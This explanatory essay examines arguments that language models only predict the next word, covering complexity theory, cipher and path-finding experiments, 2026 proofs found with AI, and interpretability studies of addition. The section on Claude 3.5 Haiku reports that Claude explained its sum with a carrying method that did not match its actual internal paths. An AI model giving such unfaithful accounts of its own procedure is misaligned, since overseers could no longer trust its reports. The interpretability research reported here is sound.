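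The number of written steps determines how far a model can go beyond TC0. The following results come mainly from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, and assume a precision of about log n bits:

| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| none, or up to about log n | only problems in TC0 |
| about n | everything a Turing machine can do in about n steps, and nothing that needs much more than n² |
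| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P |
| no limit | everything a Turing machine can do |

The proofs show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. For each of the machine's steps, the model writes a token that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. The model has no tape, so it must compute which symbol is under the head. It adds up the recorded movements to get the head's position, finds the most recent step at which the head was there, and reads the symbol written at that step. With unlimited steps, one fixed set of weights can therefore act as a universal Turing machine.

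Many of these proofs use a simplified form of attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that the form used in real language models can also simulate any Turing machine. A real model can read only a limited amount of text, so, like a real computer, it is universal only for tasks that fit within its limit.

A transformer can also provably solve more problems when it is allowed more written steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without any unproved assumption, that some problems are solvable with about n^1.01 written steps but not with about n, and that the same holds for larger numbers of steps. Earlier work had shown that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine with about t written steps, and that a Turing machine can imitate t written steps in at most about t³ steps. Together with the 1965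 theorem about time, these results already implied that a transformer can solve more problems with n^9 written steps than with n.

To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues adapted a method called padding. Suppose that n² written steps could solve nothing that n steps could not. For a problem solvable in n³ steps, the transformer could first add meaningless stars until the input has length n^1.5. Since n³ is the square of n^1.5, the supposition implies that a number of steps proportional to n^1.5 would then be enough. That is less than n², so n³ steps could solve nothing that n² steps could not. Repeating the argument extends this to n^9, which contradicts the earlier result. The same method works for any exponent above 1.

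A looped transformer adds serial steps without writing them out, by sending its results through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that such a model can carry out any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, with as many loops as chain of thought uses written steps. When the number of steps is small, loops can do more. About log n loops are enough to combine the shuffles in pairs, while log n written steps leave a model within TC0.

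These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) takes up this question. A model might also write too few steps for the task or make a mistake in one of them. These possibilities are reasons to test a particular model, but they don't establish a limit on transformers.

### What a valid argument needs

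An argument that a mechanism cannot do something must clearly define the class of mechanisms it covers. Devices that apply one threshold to one weighted sum form a clearly defined class, because anyone can check whether a device belongs to it. Descartes did not clearly define "machine" and based his idea of one on the machines he knew.

The task must be defined just as precisely, especially the length of its inputs. Any yes-or-no task on 20 binary digits has a two-layer circuit with at most about a million gates, one for each input whose answer is yes and one to combine them. So showing that a mechanism is in TC0 doesn't rule out any task whose inputs have a maximum length. Even assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, the theorem about transformers does not imply that a model will lose track of the cups after six shuffles, or after 600. Showing that would require a bound with actual numbers for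 a model of a given size. Merrill and Sabharwal add that their limits concern exact solutions, and that approximate ones need separate results.

The argument also needs a proof that covers the whole class, or it must state its assumptions plainly. Many years of failure to find a method are weaker evidence. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), William Gasarch reproduces a note he wrote two years earlier about the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The obvious improvements had brought the number of steps down to about n². He believed that no method was substantially faster, partly because so many people had tried, but he noted even then that this was not mathematical evidence. By November 2026, when he published the note, new results from OpenAI and Anthropic had made it out of date.

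Finally, the real system has to belong to the class the theorem covers. Merrill and Sabharwal wrote in 2022 that their single-pass theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. Today's language models routinely write long chains of thought, and many can also save notes in files or run programs, so the theorem, though correct, is about a different mechanism. The theorem about predicting whether programs stop still applies to a language model with notes and tools, because a computer program can reproduce everything the combined system does. The argument that a model is limited because it learned by predicting text is about its training objective, and would need a separate proof.

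## The argument that language models only predict the next word

A language model starts its training by predicting how texts continue. The strongest form of the critics' argument is that this training rewards a model for continuing a text as its author did, and never checks whether the continuation is true or valid. A likely continuation can still be false, and a list of steps can look like a proof without being one. Critics conclude that a model will get things right only where the training text supplies a close enough pattern, and that it will fail on problems that are really new.

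In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the best-known phrase for this kind of criticism. They meant that a model strings words together by probability, without reference to what the words mean. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Grzankowski, Downes and Forber point out that this is separate from the claim that models only predict the next word. A next-word predictor might use meanings to predict, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting anything.

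In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Murray Shanahan (2024) objects to readers who attribute this argument to him. In an earlier paper he wrote that a bare language model does not really know anything, because fundamentally all it does is predict sequences. He explains that he was discussing when the word "belief" is appropriate. A simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot, look inside and report whether it is full of water, and Shanahan thinks the word suits creatures that can find things out this way. He finds it more appropriate for systems with cameras, web access or robot bodies. His view of when to use the word does not limit which questions a model can answer.

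In *When it Comes to AI*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that a deployed language model cannot run small experiments, plan, learn or want anything, because the network is fixed once training ends and the same network produces every word of every reply. But a universal Turing machine also has fixed rules, and a language model can use the text it writes as a tape. A fixed network can therefore take part in a process that tries something, records the result and tries something else. Whether such a system wants anything is a question about its inner life, and answering it would not settle which problems the system can solve.

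*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) gives a more technical version of the argument. It describes a model as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The state is the text the model can read at once, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Højer argues that anything resembling logic in the output reflects regularities in the training data, so the model matches patterns and does not genuinely reason.

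A language model can correctly be described as a Markov process, but that rules out very little about what it can do. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of only 1,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible full-length states. An arithmometer is also a Markov process, because each new position of its dials as the operator turns the crank depends only on the machine's present state, and it can add. Højer has a stronger argument when he says that training does not guarantee consistency. He proposes measuring how much a model's predictions shift when someone rewords a problem without changing its logic. A large shift would be a real defect, but a model without guaranteed consistency could still be right nearly every time.

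### Three things called the mechanism

"It only predicts the next word" can describe the training objective, the way a model produces text, or the procedure inside the trained network, and the evidence for each is different.

The training objective is a score. For a text made of the tokens x_1, x_2 and so on up to x_n, training adjusts the weights to raise

log P(x_1) + log P(x_2 | x_1) + … + log P(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1))

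where P(x_2 | x_1) is the probability that the model gives to the second token after reading the first. With natural logarithms, a token that the model expected with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69, and one that it expected with probability 0.9 contributes −0.11. Only the probabilities enter the score. Two networks that assign the same probabilities get the same score, even if one looks up a stored phrase and the other does a calculation.

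Producing text one token at a time is a matter of output format. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, note that the chain rule of probability applies to any text whatever:

P(r_1, r_2, …, r_n) = P(r_1) × P(r_2 | r_1) × … × P(r_n | r_1, …, r_(n−1))

A system that outputs one token at a time can reproduce any way of choosing whole texts. After "547 × 312 =", a perfect predictor of correct arithmetic would output 1, then 7, 0, 6, 6 and 4. A mechanical calculator would show the same digits in the same order if a cover over its dials slid back one digit at a time. People also speak one word at a time, but this doesn't mean they have no idea how their sentences will end.

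A well-known objection is that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of getting 200 tokens in a row right is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. Bachmann and Nagarajan answer that a system could check its work, go back and choose again. If checking caught and repaired 99 of every 100 errors, the chance of getting all 200 right would rise to about 98 per cent. The objection therefore applies to systems that never correct themselves.

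Nobody writes the procedure a network uses to turn text into probabilities, so researchers have to find it by experiment. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid. They found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board.

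Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes an example from a full-sized model, Anthropic's Claude. In a document with fixed-width lines, a model has to predict where each line will break. Anthropic researchers found that Claude does this by tracking how many characters the current line contains and comparing the count with the expected line length. The network represents the counts as points along a curve that winds through six dimensions. A separate feature for each of a hundred possible counts would be wasteful, and a single number that grew with the count would be too imprecise. To compare two quantities, the network rotates one curve against another.

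A model that predicts a line break is predicting the next token, since a line break is a token. It does this by counting and comparing, so saying that it "only" predicts the next token is as unjustified as saying that it "only" multiplies matrices.

### Training by reward

Most language models go through further training with a goal other than predicting existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that the move from purely reducing prediction errors to maximising reward may be one of the main reasons for the improved reasoning of o1, OpenAI's 2024 model.

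The two objectives can favour different answers. A familiar puzzle has a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Suppose that 70 of every 100 documents containing the puzzle give the wrong answer and the rest give the right one. If p is the probability that a model assigns to the wrong answer, its average prediction score is

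0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)

If 70 per cent of the training text answers a question with "10 cents", a common mistake, and the rest with "5 cents", the correct answer, a model predicts that text best when it gives "10 cents" a probability p of 0.7. It then repeats the mistake 70 per cent of the time. If a grader instead awards one point for "5 cents" and none for "10 cents", the average reward is 1 − p, which is highest at p = 0. Training the model to maximise that reward pushes it away from the text it learned from. It still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but these probabilities no longer estimate what some author wrote.

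Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this later training has changed the function of language models, where "function" means what someone designed a thing to do. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children started playing with it and its makers added colours and moulds, so now it is a toy. WD-40 was made to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers seem not to have altered the basic product for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues would still call it a water displacer. They think language models are like Play-Doh, because developers have trained them further to answer questions and give advice.

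This is a reasonable answer to what language models are for, but it is less useful for deciding what they can do. WD-40 loosens a stiff hinge whatever we call it. Similarly, the change in training affects what a model can do because it changes the weights, whether or not people still call the result a next-token predictor.

### The comparison with evolution

Alexander's main reply is that critics confuse the process that shaped a system with the steps the system now takes. Evolution shaped human brains by favouring people who survived and had children, but a person solving an equation may be thinking about carrying a one, not about how to have children. In the same way, he argues, prediction shaped the network, but the network's steps need not resemble guessing words. He also holds that brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input, although his argument against the critics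 doesn't depend on this.

In one thought experiment, each generation of a hundred thousand chimpanzees has to guess the next word in passages people wrote on the internet, and only the best one per cent breed. After a while, chimpanzees that often guess "the" take over. Later ones complete "the Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and their descendants learn grammar. If breeding continued for a trillion years, some might learn mathematics, because knowing mathematics helps predict mathematical texts.

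Nobody knows what such animals would be like. Evolution also shows that a simple criterion can lead to elaborate abilities but does not always do so. Bacteria have been under pressure to survive and reproduce for billions of years, and they still cannot do algebra. The comparison therefore refutes the claim that prediction can produce only shallow word-matching, but it does not show what prediction has produced in a particular network.

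Grzankowski and colleagues draw a different lesson from biology. They argue that the "gene's-eye view", on which natural selection acts only on genes, fails because genes have to work together in genomes and organisms. They imagine one language model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, but only the first is good at naming the pitchers of the 1970s. To explain the difference, we need to know what associations among words each model has learned. Their example also counts against the original argument, because we can't work out which model can explain how to whisk an egg from a description that fits both equally well.

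### Whether the mechanism is already known

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the idea that anything important about these networks is still unknown. They argue that we know the networks' structure because people designed and built them, and that we also know what the networks are for and what mathematical function they are supposed to approximate. In their view, talk of mystery misuses the word "understanding" and helps to sell AI. They add that every computational system, even a pendulum, can behave in ways that experts cannot predict.

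Much of this is correct. A developer can read every weight in a language model and repeat every multiplication. This is a rare case in which someone has the complete description of a deterministic system, namely the rules F and G that give its next state and its output. Ignorance about a network is also no evidence that it is conscious.

According to one published reply, people know the top and bottom of Marr's three levels, the task and the physical implementation, but not the algorithm in between. The reply uses the example of a chess program. If you wanted to beat the program, and already knew that it plays chess and how its computer works, it would still help a great deal to learn that it looks only three moves ahead, because you could set a trap that takes four. Researchers have yet to discover most facts of this kind about trained networks.

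Guest and colleagues also ask why many units should be harder to understand than one, and hold that networks can provide only correlations. Exclusive-or illustrates the answer to their question, since no single threshold unit can compute it but three together can. The limit they claim, that networks provide only correlations, does not follow from the design. Someone who knows all the weights can find out what a model will do by running it, but that is very different from deducing a general limit from the phrase "statistical model". If the algorithm is largely unknown, both critics and enthusiasts need evidence before they say what it can't do or must be doing.

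### Probable and improbable answers

There is good evidence that training on text affects which errors models make. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the task that models were trained on to predict their errors. Biologists reason similarly about Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds and has to find them months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which relies much less on hidden seeds.

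"Embers of Autoregression" tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". The same short procedure decodes any message with any shift, so neither the size of the shift nor the wording of the message should matter.

Both did. To vary the wording, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words to make the least probable set. These were some of GPT-4's scores:

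| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | probable answer: 51% | improbable answer: 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | probable answer: 97% | improbable answer: 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | common variant: 42% | rare variant: 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | probable sentence: 21% | improbable sentence: 11% |

People often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, while a shift of 12 is over a hundred times rarer. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This mistake is a fluent English sentence that begins with a similar word, whereas a faulty decoding machine would be more likely to produce gibberish.

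McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) is proportional to P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the answer is in general. For a cipher, only one answer fits, so the second factor should make no difference. But suppose a network has learned the cipher imperfectly. It gives the right answer a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and the wrong answer is 20 times as common. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the wrong answer has the higher score. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's errors should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it actually does.

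A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a chain of thought. o1 did much better than the earlier models in many cases, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. On an easy sorting task, it sorted words equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when all the words began with "i", which made the task harder, it did better with alphabetical order, the more common of the two.

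Sometimes only the amount of work differed. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent, but it wrote far more tokens when using the second letters. An arithmometer likewise needs more turns of the crank to multiply 312 by 547 than to multiply 547 by 312, though the product is the same.

These scores come from 2023 and 2024 models and are weak evidence of how well a current model would decode a cipher, especially one that can write and run a short program. The experiments also varied the probability of the text and the task but not the training objective. Attributing the results to next-word prediction in particular would call for a comparison with a network trained on the same texts in some other way. The results more directly support the broader conclusion that a network that learns from text does better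 with the kinds of text that appeared most often in its training.

### The path-finding task

Bachmann and Nagarajan did vary the training. They wanted to know whether training on the next token could prevent a network from learning something it was otherwise able to learn. Their task uses a graph in which several separate paths lead out from one starting point, for example:

7 → 12 → 40 → 66

7 → 3 → 58 → 31

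7 → 21 → 9 → 84

The network receives the connections in a scrambled order, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 31. It has to output the path 7, 3, 58, 31. An easy method is to begin at 31, trace the only path back to 7 and reverse it.

Standard training makes this hard to discover. When the network learns to predict the third number, its input already includes the correct second number, so it only has to look up which number follows 3. The same shortcut works for the fourth number. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. Once the network has learned the shortcut, it can learn to look ahead only from the choice between 12, 3 and 21.

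That single choice gives very little guidance. Suppose the right method has three steps and the network could try ten possible operations at each. With feedback after every step, it would need to try at most 30 operations. If it learns only whether the final result is right, it may have to try up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a general version of this result under stated assumptions.

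The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on 200,000 examples. The networks reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same size and shape, they did about as well as if they had picked a path at random, so with five paths they were right roughly one time in five. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, nearly all the networks followed that path to its end, as they would if they were using the shortcut.

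Two changes to the training helped. The first was to hide the earlier parts of the correct answer, so that the network had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked for some of the easier graphs, but usually the networks could not even learn the training examples. The second was to have the network write the path backwards from the goal. Even small networks trained from scratch could then solve the task.

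The network that wrote the path backwards was still trained to predict the next token, so the failure came from combining that objective with an order of writing in which the first step is the hardest. A model that can write a chain of thought could write the backward path first and then copy it out in reverse. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects story-writing, where an author may need to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that appears earlier in the text, but they did not test this.

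### Mathematics in 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a hard test for the claim that models can only repeat patterns from their training text, because no published text contained the answers. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI followed this in September with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October with 706 significant results at once.

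On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a proof-checking language. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day.

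According to Alpöge, as reported in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. By this account, the result is joint work, but a large part of it came from a language model.

Nobody could produce such a proof by stringing together sentences that only sound mathematical, because Lean checks every step. The proof also shows that the argument from accumulating errors establishes little by itself. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected mistake, the chance of getting 17 million lines right would be about one in 24 million. Those odds don't apply to a system that can test a line, reject it and write another.

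Defenders of the argument could say that the models are recombining ideas from their training text. This has some support. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody had put them together before. But mathematicians also build on familiar ideas. If recombining patterns can settle questions that people had failed to answer for decades, then the fact that a model matches patterns is no longer a reason to expect it to fail on new problems.

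Forecasts based on what models had not yet done fared badly too. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given AI a 10 per cent chance of solving another of the million-dollar Millennium problems by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that AI might help prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis, though the attempt led to a related new result. Events within three months showed that this failure did not mark a limit of language models.

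Success in mathematics does not guarantee success elsewhere. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics has an unusual advantage because a program can check the answers, both during training and afterwards, while no such program exists for wedding plans.

McCoy and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were predicting "X is harder than Y" for language models, not claiming that models can't do X. Progress can disprove the second kind of claim while leaving the first intact. On the least probable cipher messages, accuracy rose from 13 per cent with GPT-4 to 47 per cent with o1, which would have counted against a claim that the task was impossible. Yet both models did better on probable messages, as predicted. That prediction would still hold if a later model scored 99 per cent on improbable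 messages and 99.9 per cent on probable ones. Someone who uses a language model to copy out part numbers can therefore check the oddest-looking ones first.

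## How a language model adds two numbers

Researchers can predict some of a language model's mistakes from the probability of a text, without looking inside the model. Several groups have looked inside models to study how they add, mostly using sums that a model answers in a single pass, without a chain of thought. The groups disagree about part of what they found.

### Reading a network's procedure

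A transformer represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, and thousands of small units called neurons help to change that list in each layer. Researchers can record all of these numbers for any input, but it is hard to find out which ones matter and what they stand for.

Researchers usually start by looking for a pattern in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They might find a formula, called a probe, that recovers the last digit of a sum from these activations. A working probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a practised listener might be able to tell which digit an arithmometer, a mechanical calculator, was adding from its clicks, but muffling the clicks would not change the total.

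The second step is to change the pattern and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Suppose a model gives 95 for 36 + 59 and 71 for 12 + 59. A researcher stores the list of numbers the model computes for the 36, then runs the model on 12 + 59 and swaps in the stored list for the 12's. If the answer changes from 71 to 95, the later layers must be getting the first number from that list. Researchers call this activation patching. They can also set some neurons to zero, or steer the model by pushing a pattern towards a chosen value.

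Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use changes of this kind to define when a system runs a particular algorithm. School addition has an intermediate value, the carry, which is 1 for 36 + 59. If someone forces the carry to 0, the algorithm gives 85. By their definition, a network runs this algorithm only if some part of it stands for the carry, and setting that part to 0 makes the network answer 85. In general, if L is the network and H the algorithm,

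τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's values. The equation must hold for every change in a specified set. Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network because it leaves out detail but still gives the right result for each change.

Several neurons together can represent one value. In one of their examples, an algorithm takes four binary inputs. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if both checks give the same result. The network represents the first check with two neurons rather than one. One computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), so the inputs are equal exactly when the two neurons have the same value. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the checks give different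 results, so the output is 0. Replacing the two neurons' values with those from a run on 1, 1, 1, 1 should change the result of the first check and turn the output into 1, and it does.

This definition is much stricter than matching states to states, which Putnam and Searle thought anyone could do for any physical system. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a complicated enough translation might itself perform the computation that the network is supposed to perform. Geiger and colleagues take seriously the question of which translations to allow, and think the best way to explore it is to ask which ones help to predict behaviour on new inputs.

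### Adding by rotation

If the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle, moving forward one day is a turn of 360°/7, or about 51.4°. Moving nine days forward from Friday is a turn of about 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, or two days. The full turn leads back to Friday, so the result is Sunday, and the extra week doesn't have to be subtracted separately.

A circle with ten points does the same for last digits. Each unit is a turn of 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. The two angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 36 + 59.

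A network can add angles without measuring them. The point at angle A has the coordinates cos A and sin A, and

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

so a few multiplications are enough. Earlier researchers had found this method, known as the "Clock" algorithm, in tiny networks trained only on arithmetic with remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for it in three ordinary language models. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98 per cent.

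All three models represent a number by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and by a quantity that grows steadily with the number. A circle combined with a steady climb makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in only the helix in place of the full list of numbers. On their measure of how strongly a patch favours the right answer, the full list scored 8.34, the helix 7.21, and a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no useful effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

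In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 copies the two helices to the final token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the neurons combine the two helices, but they suspect that the model uses formulas like the two above. The helix for the sum explained less in Llama than in the other two models, and they think Llama likely uses a modified procedure.

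Adding numbers along a straight line would require extreme precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's numbers, but adding along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 per cent right. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle that repeats every 100 but 36° apart on the one that repeats every 10, so the small circles help to separate numbers that are close together on the large one.

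### A collection of rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion about some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and tested subtraction, multiplication and division as well as addition. Using patching, they found a small set of components that accounted for 96 per cent of Llama 3 8B's performance on problems it answered correctly. Within these components, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers accounted for most of this performance.

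Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. For example, if a second rule covers numbers from 140 to 165 and a third covers numbers ending in 8, only 158 fits all three.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the most important neurons into such types. When they switched off one type at a time, accuracy on the problems that the corresponding rule should cover fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of memorised rules, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

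The researchers acknowledge that they identified only types they could recognise. They also counted a neuron as following a rule if its activity overlapped enough with the rule's predictions, and some neurons did not activate on problems that their rule should have covered. The experiments are good evidence that these neurons cause the right answers, but weaker evidence that the rules describe everything the neurons do.

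### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Single neurons in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million "features", which are often easier to interpret. They traced how these features affect one another for a given input, then tested the result by changing the original model.

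For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

- The first path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The second path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The second path uses a memorised table of single-digit sums, like the pamphlet in Levesque's room. But the pamphlet's method needs a carry to get the tens digit, while here the tens digit comes from the rough estimate.

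The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but when the researchers traced how Claude had produced that 95, they found the same two paths as before. They explain that a model learns to add and learns to describe adding through different processes. Training on text rewards it for explanations like the ones people write, whether or not they match what happens inside the network.

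A model's account of its own procedure is therefore poor evidence of how it works, at least when the model answers first and explains afterwards. Steps written before the answer are different because the model can read and use them. But Lindsey and colleagues found cases where even this reasoning did not match the internal process.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if these features supply the last digit.

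These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the inputs they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

### One adder for numbers, weekdays and months

Language models also arrange the names of the weekdays and months in circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B counts forward from a day or month by turning it into a number and adding, rather than by moving round the circle. It answers "six months after August" by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning 14 into February, as *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains in plainer terms. Both publications come from the AI research company Goodfire.

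The circles that do the adding have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and not 7 or 12. If Monday is 1, then Friday is 5, and nine days later is 5 + 9 = 14:

| Circle | Friday (5) | Nine days | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

The first three circles give the same results for 4 and 14, but the fourth gives different results. A later step has to turn 14 into Sunday. The numbering here is only an illustration, because Feucht and colleagues could not establish how the model numbers the weekdays. Some of their experiments worked best with Monday as 5, and others with Saturday as 0. Their experiments with months gave clearer results.

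The main evidence comes from moving the model's internal results between tasks. When the researchers patched the result for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched the result for six months after August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60 per cent of the patches from months into sums gave either the predicted number or that number plus 100, and none made the model name a month.

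Most of the adding happens in layer 18, where the researchers found 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, that form groups with different periods. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer cut it to 86 per cent.

Feucht and colleagues also measured how closely the model fits a simple algorithm, in the sense of Geiger and colleagues. They swapped in either the starting month or the number of months from another question and checked whether the model gave the answer the algorithm predicts. It did in 93 per cent of swaps for the starting month and 97 per cent for the number of months. For ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted answer in only 62 to 64 per cent of cases when they swapped one of the two numbers, but in 97 per cent when they swapped the finished sum. The model seems to mix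 the two numbers of an ordinary sum before layer 18 finishes adding them.

The account also doesn't explain why the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size to steer the model's answers by moving the sum round them. Goodfire calls it "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

### Where the studies conflict

The four studies measured different things, so their percentages do not form a ranking:

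| Study | Proposed procedure | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | rotation on a helix | formulas for GPT-J's main neurons work about 75% as well as the neurons themselves |
| Nikankin and colleagues | many separate rules of thumb | rules fit 91% of the main neurons |
| Lindsey and colleagues | rough size and last digit in parallel | no overall figure for addition |
| Feucht and colleagues | addition on several circles, then conversion | 28 neurons in layer 18 keep accuracy at 86%, compared with 95% |

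The sharpest disagreement is between the first two studies. Both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot fully explain it. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use circular patterns, but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

Some of the conflict comes from describing the same thing at different levels of detail. A neuron that is active whenever a sum leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5 follows a rule of thumb when considered alone, but it also works with other neurons of the same period to mark a position on a circle. Both descriptions could be true of one network. Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude's path for the last digit as a memorised table, which could likewise be a coarse description of a circle with ten points.

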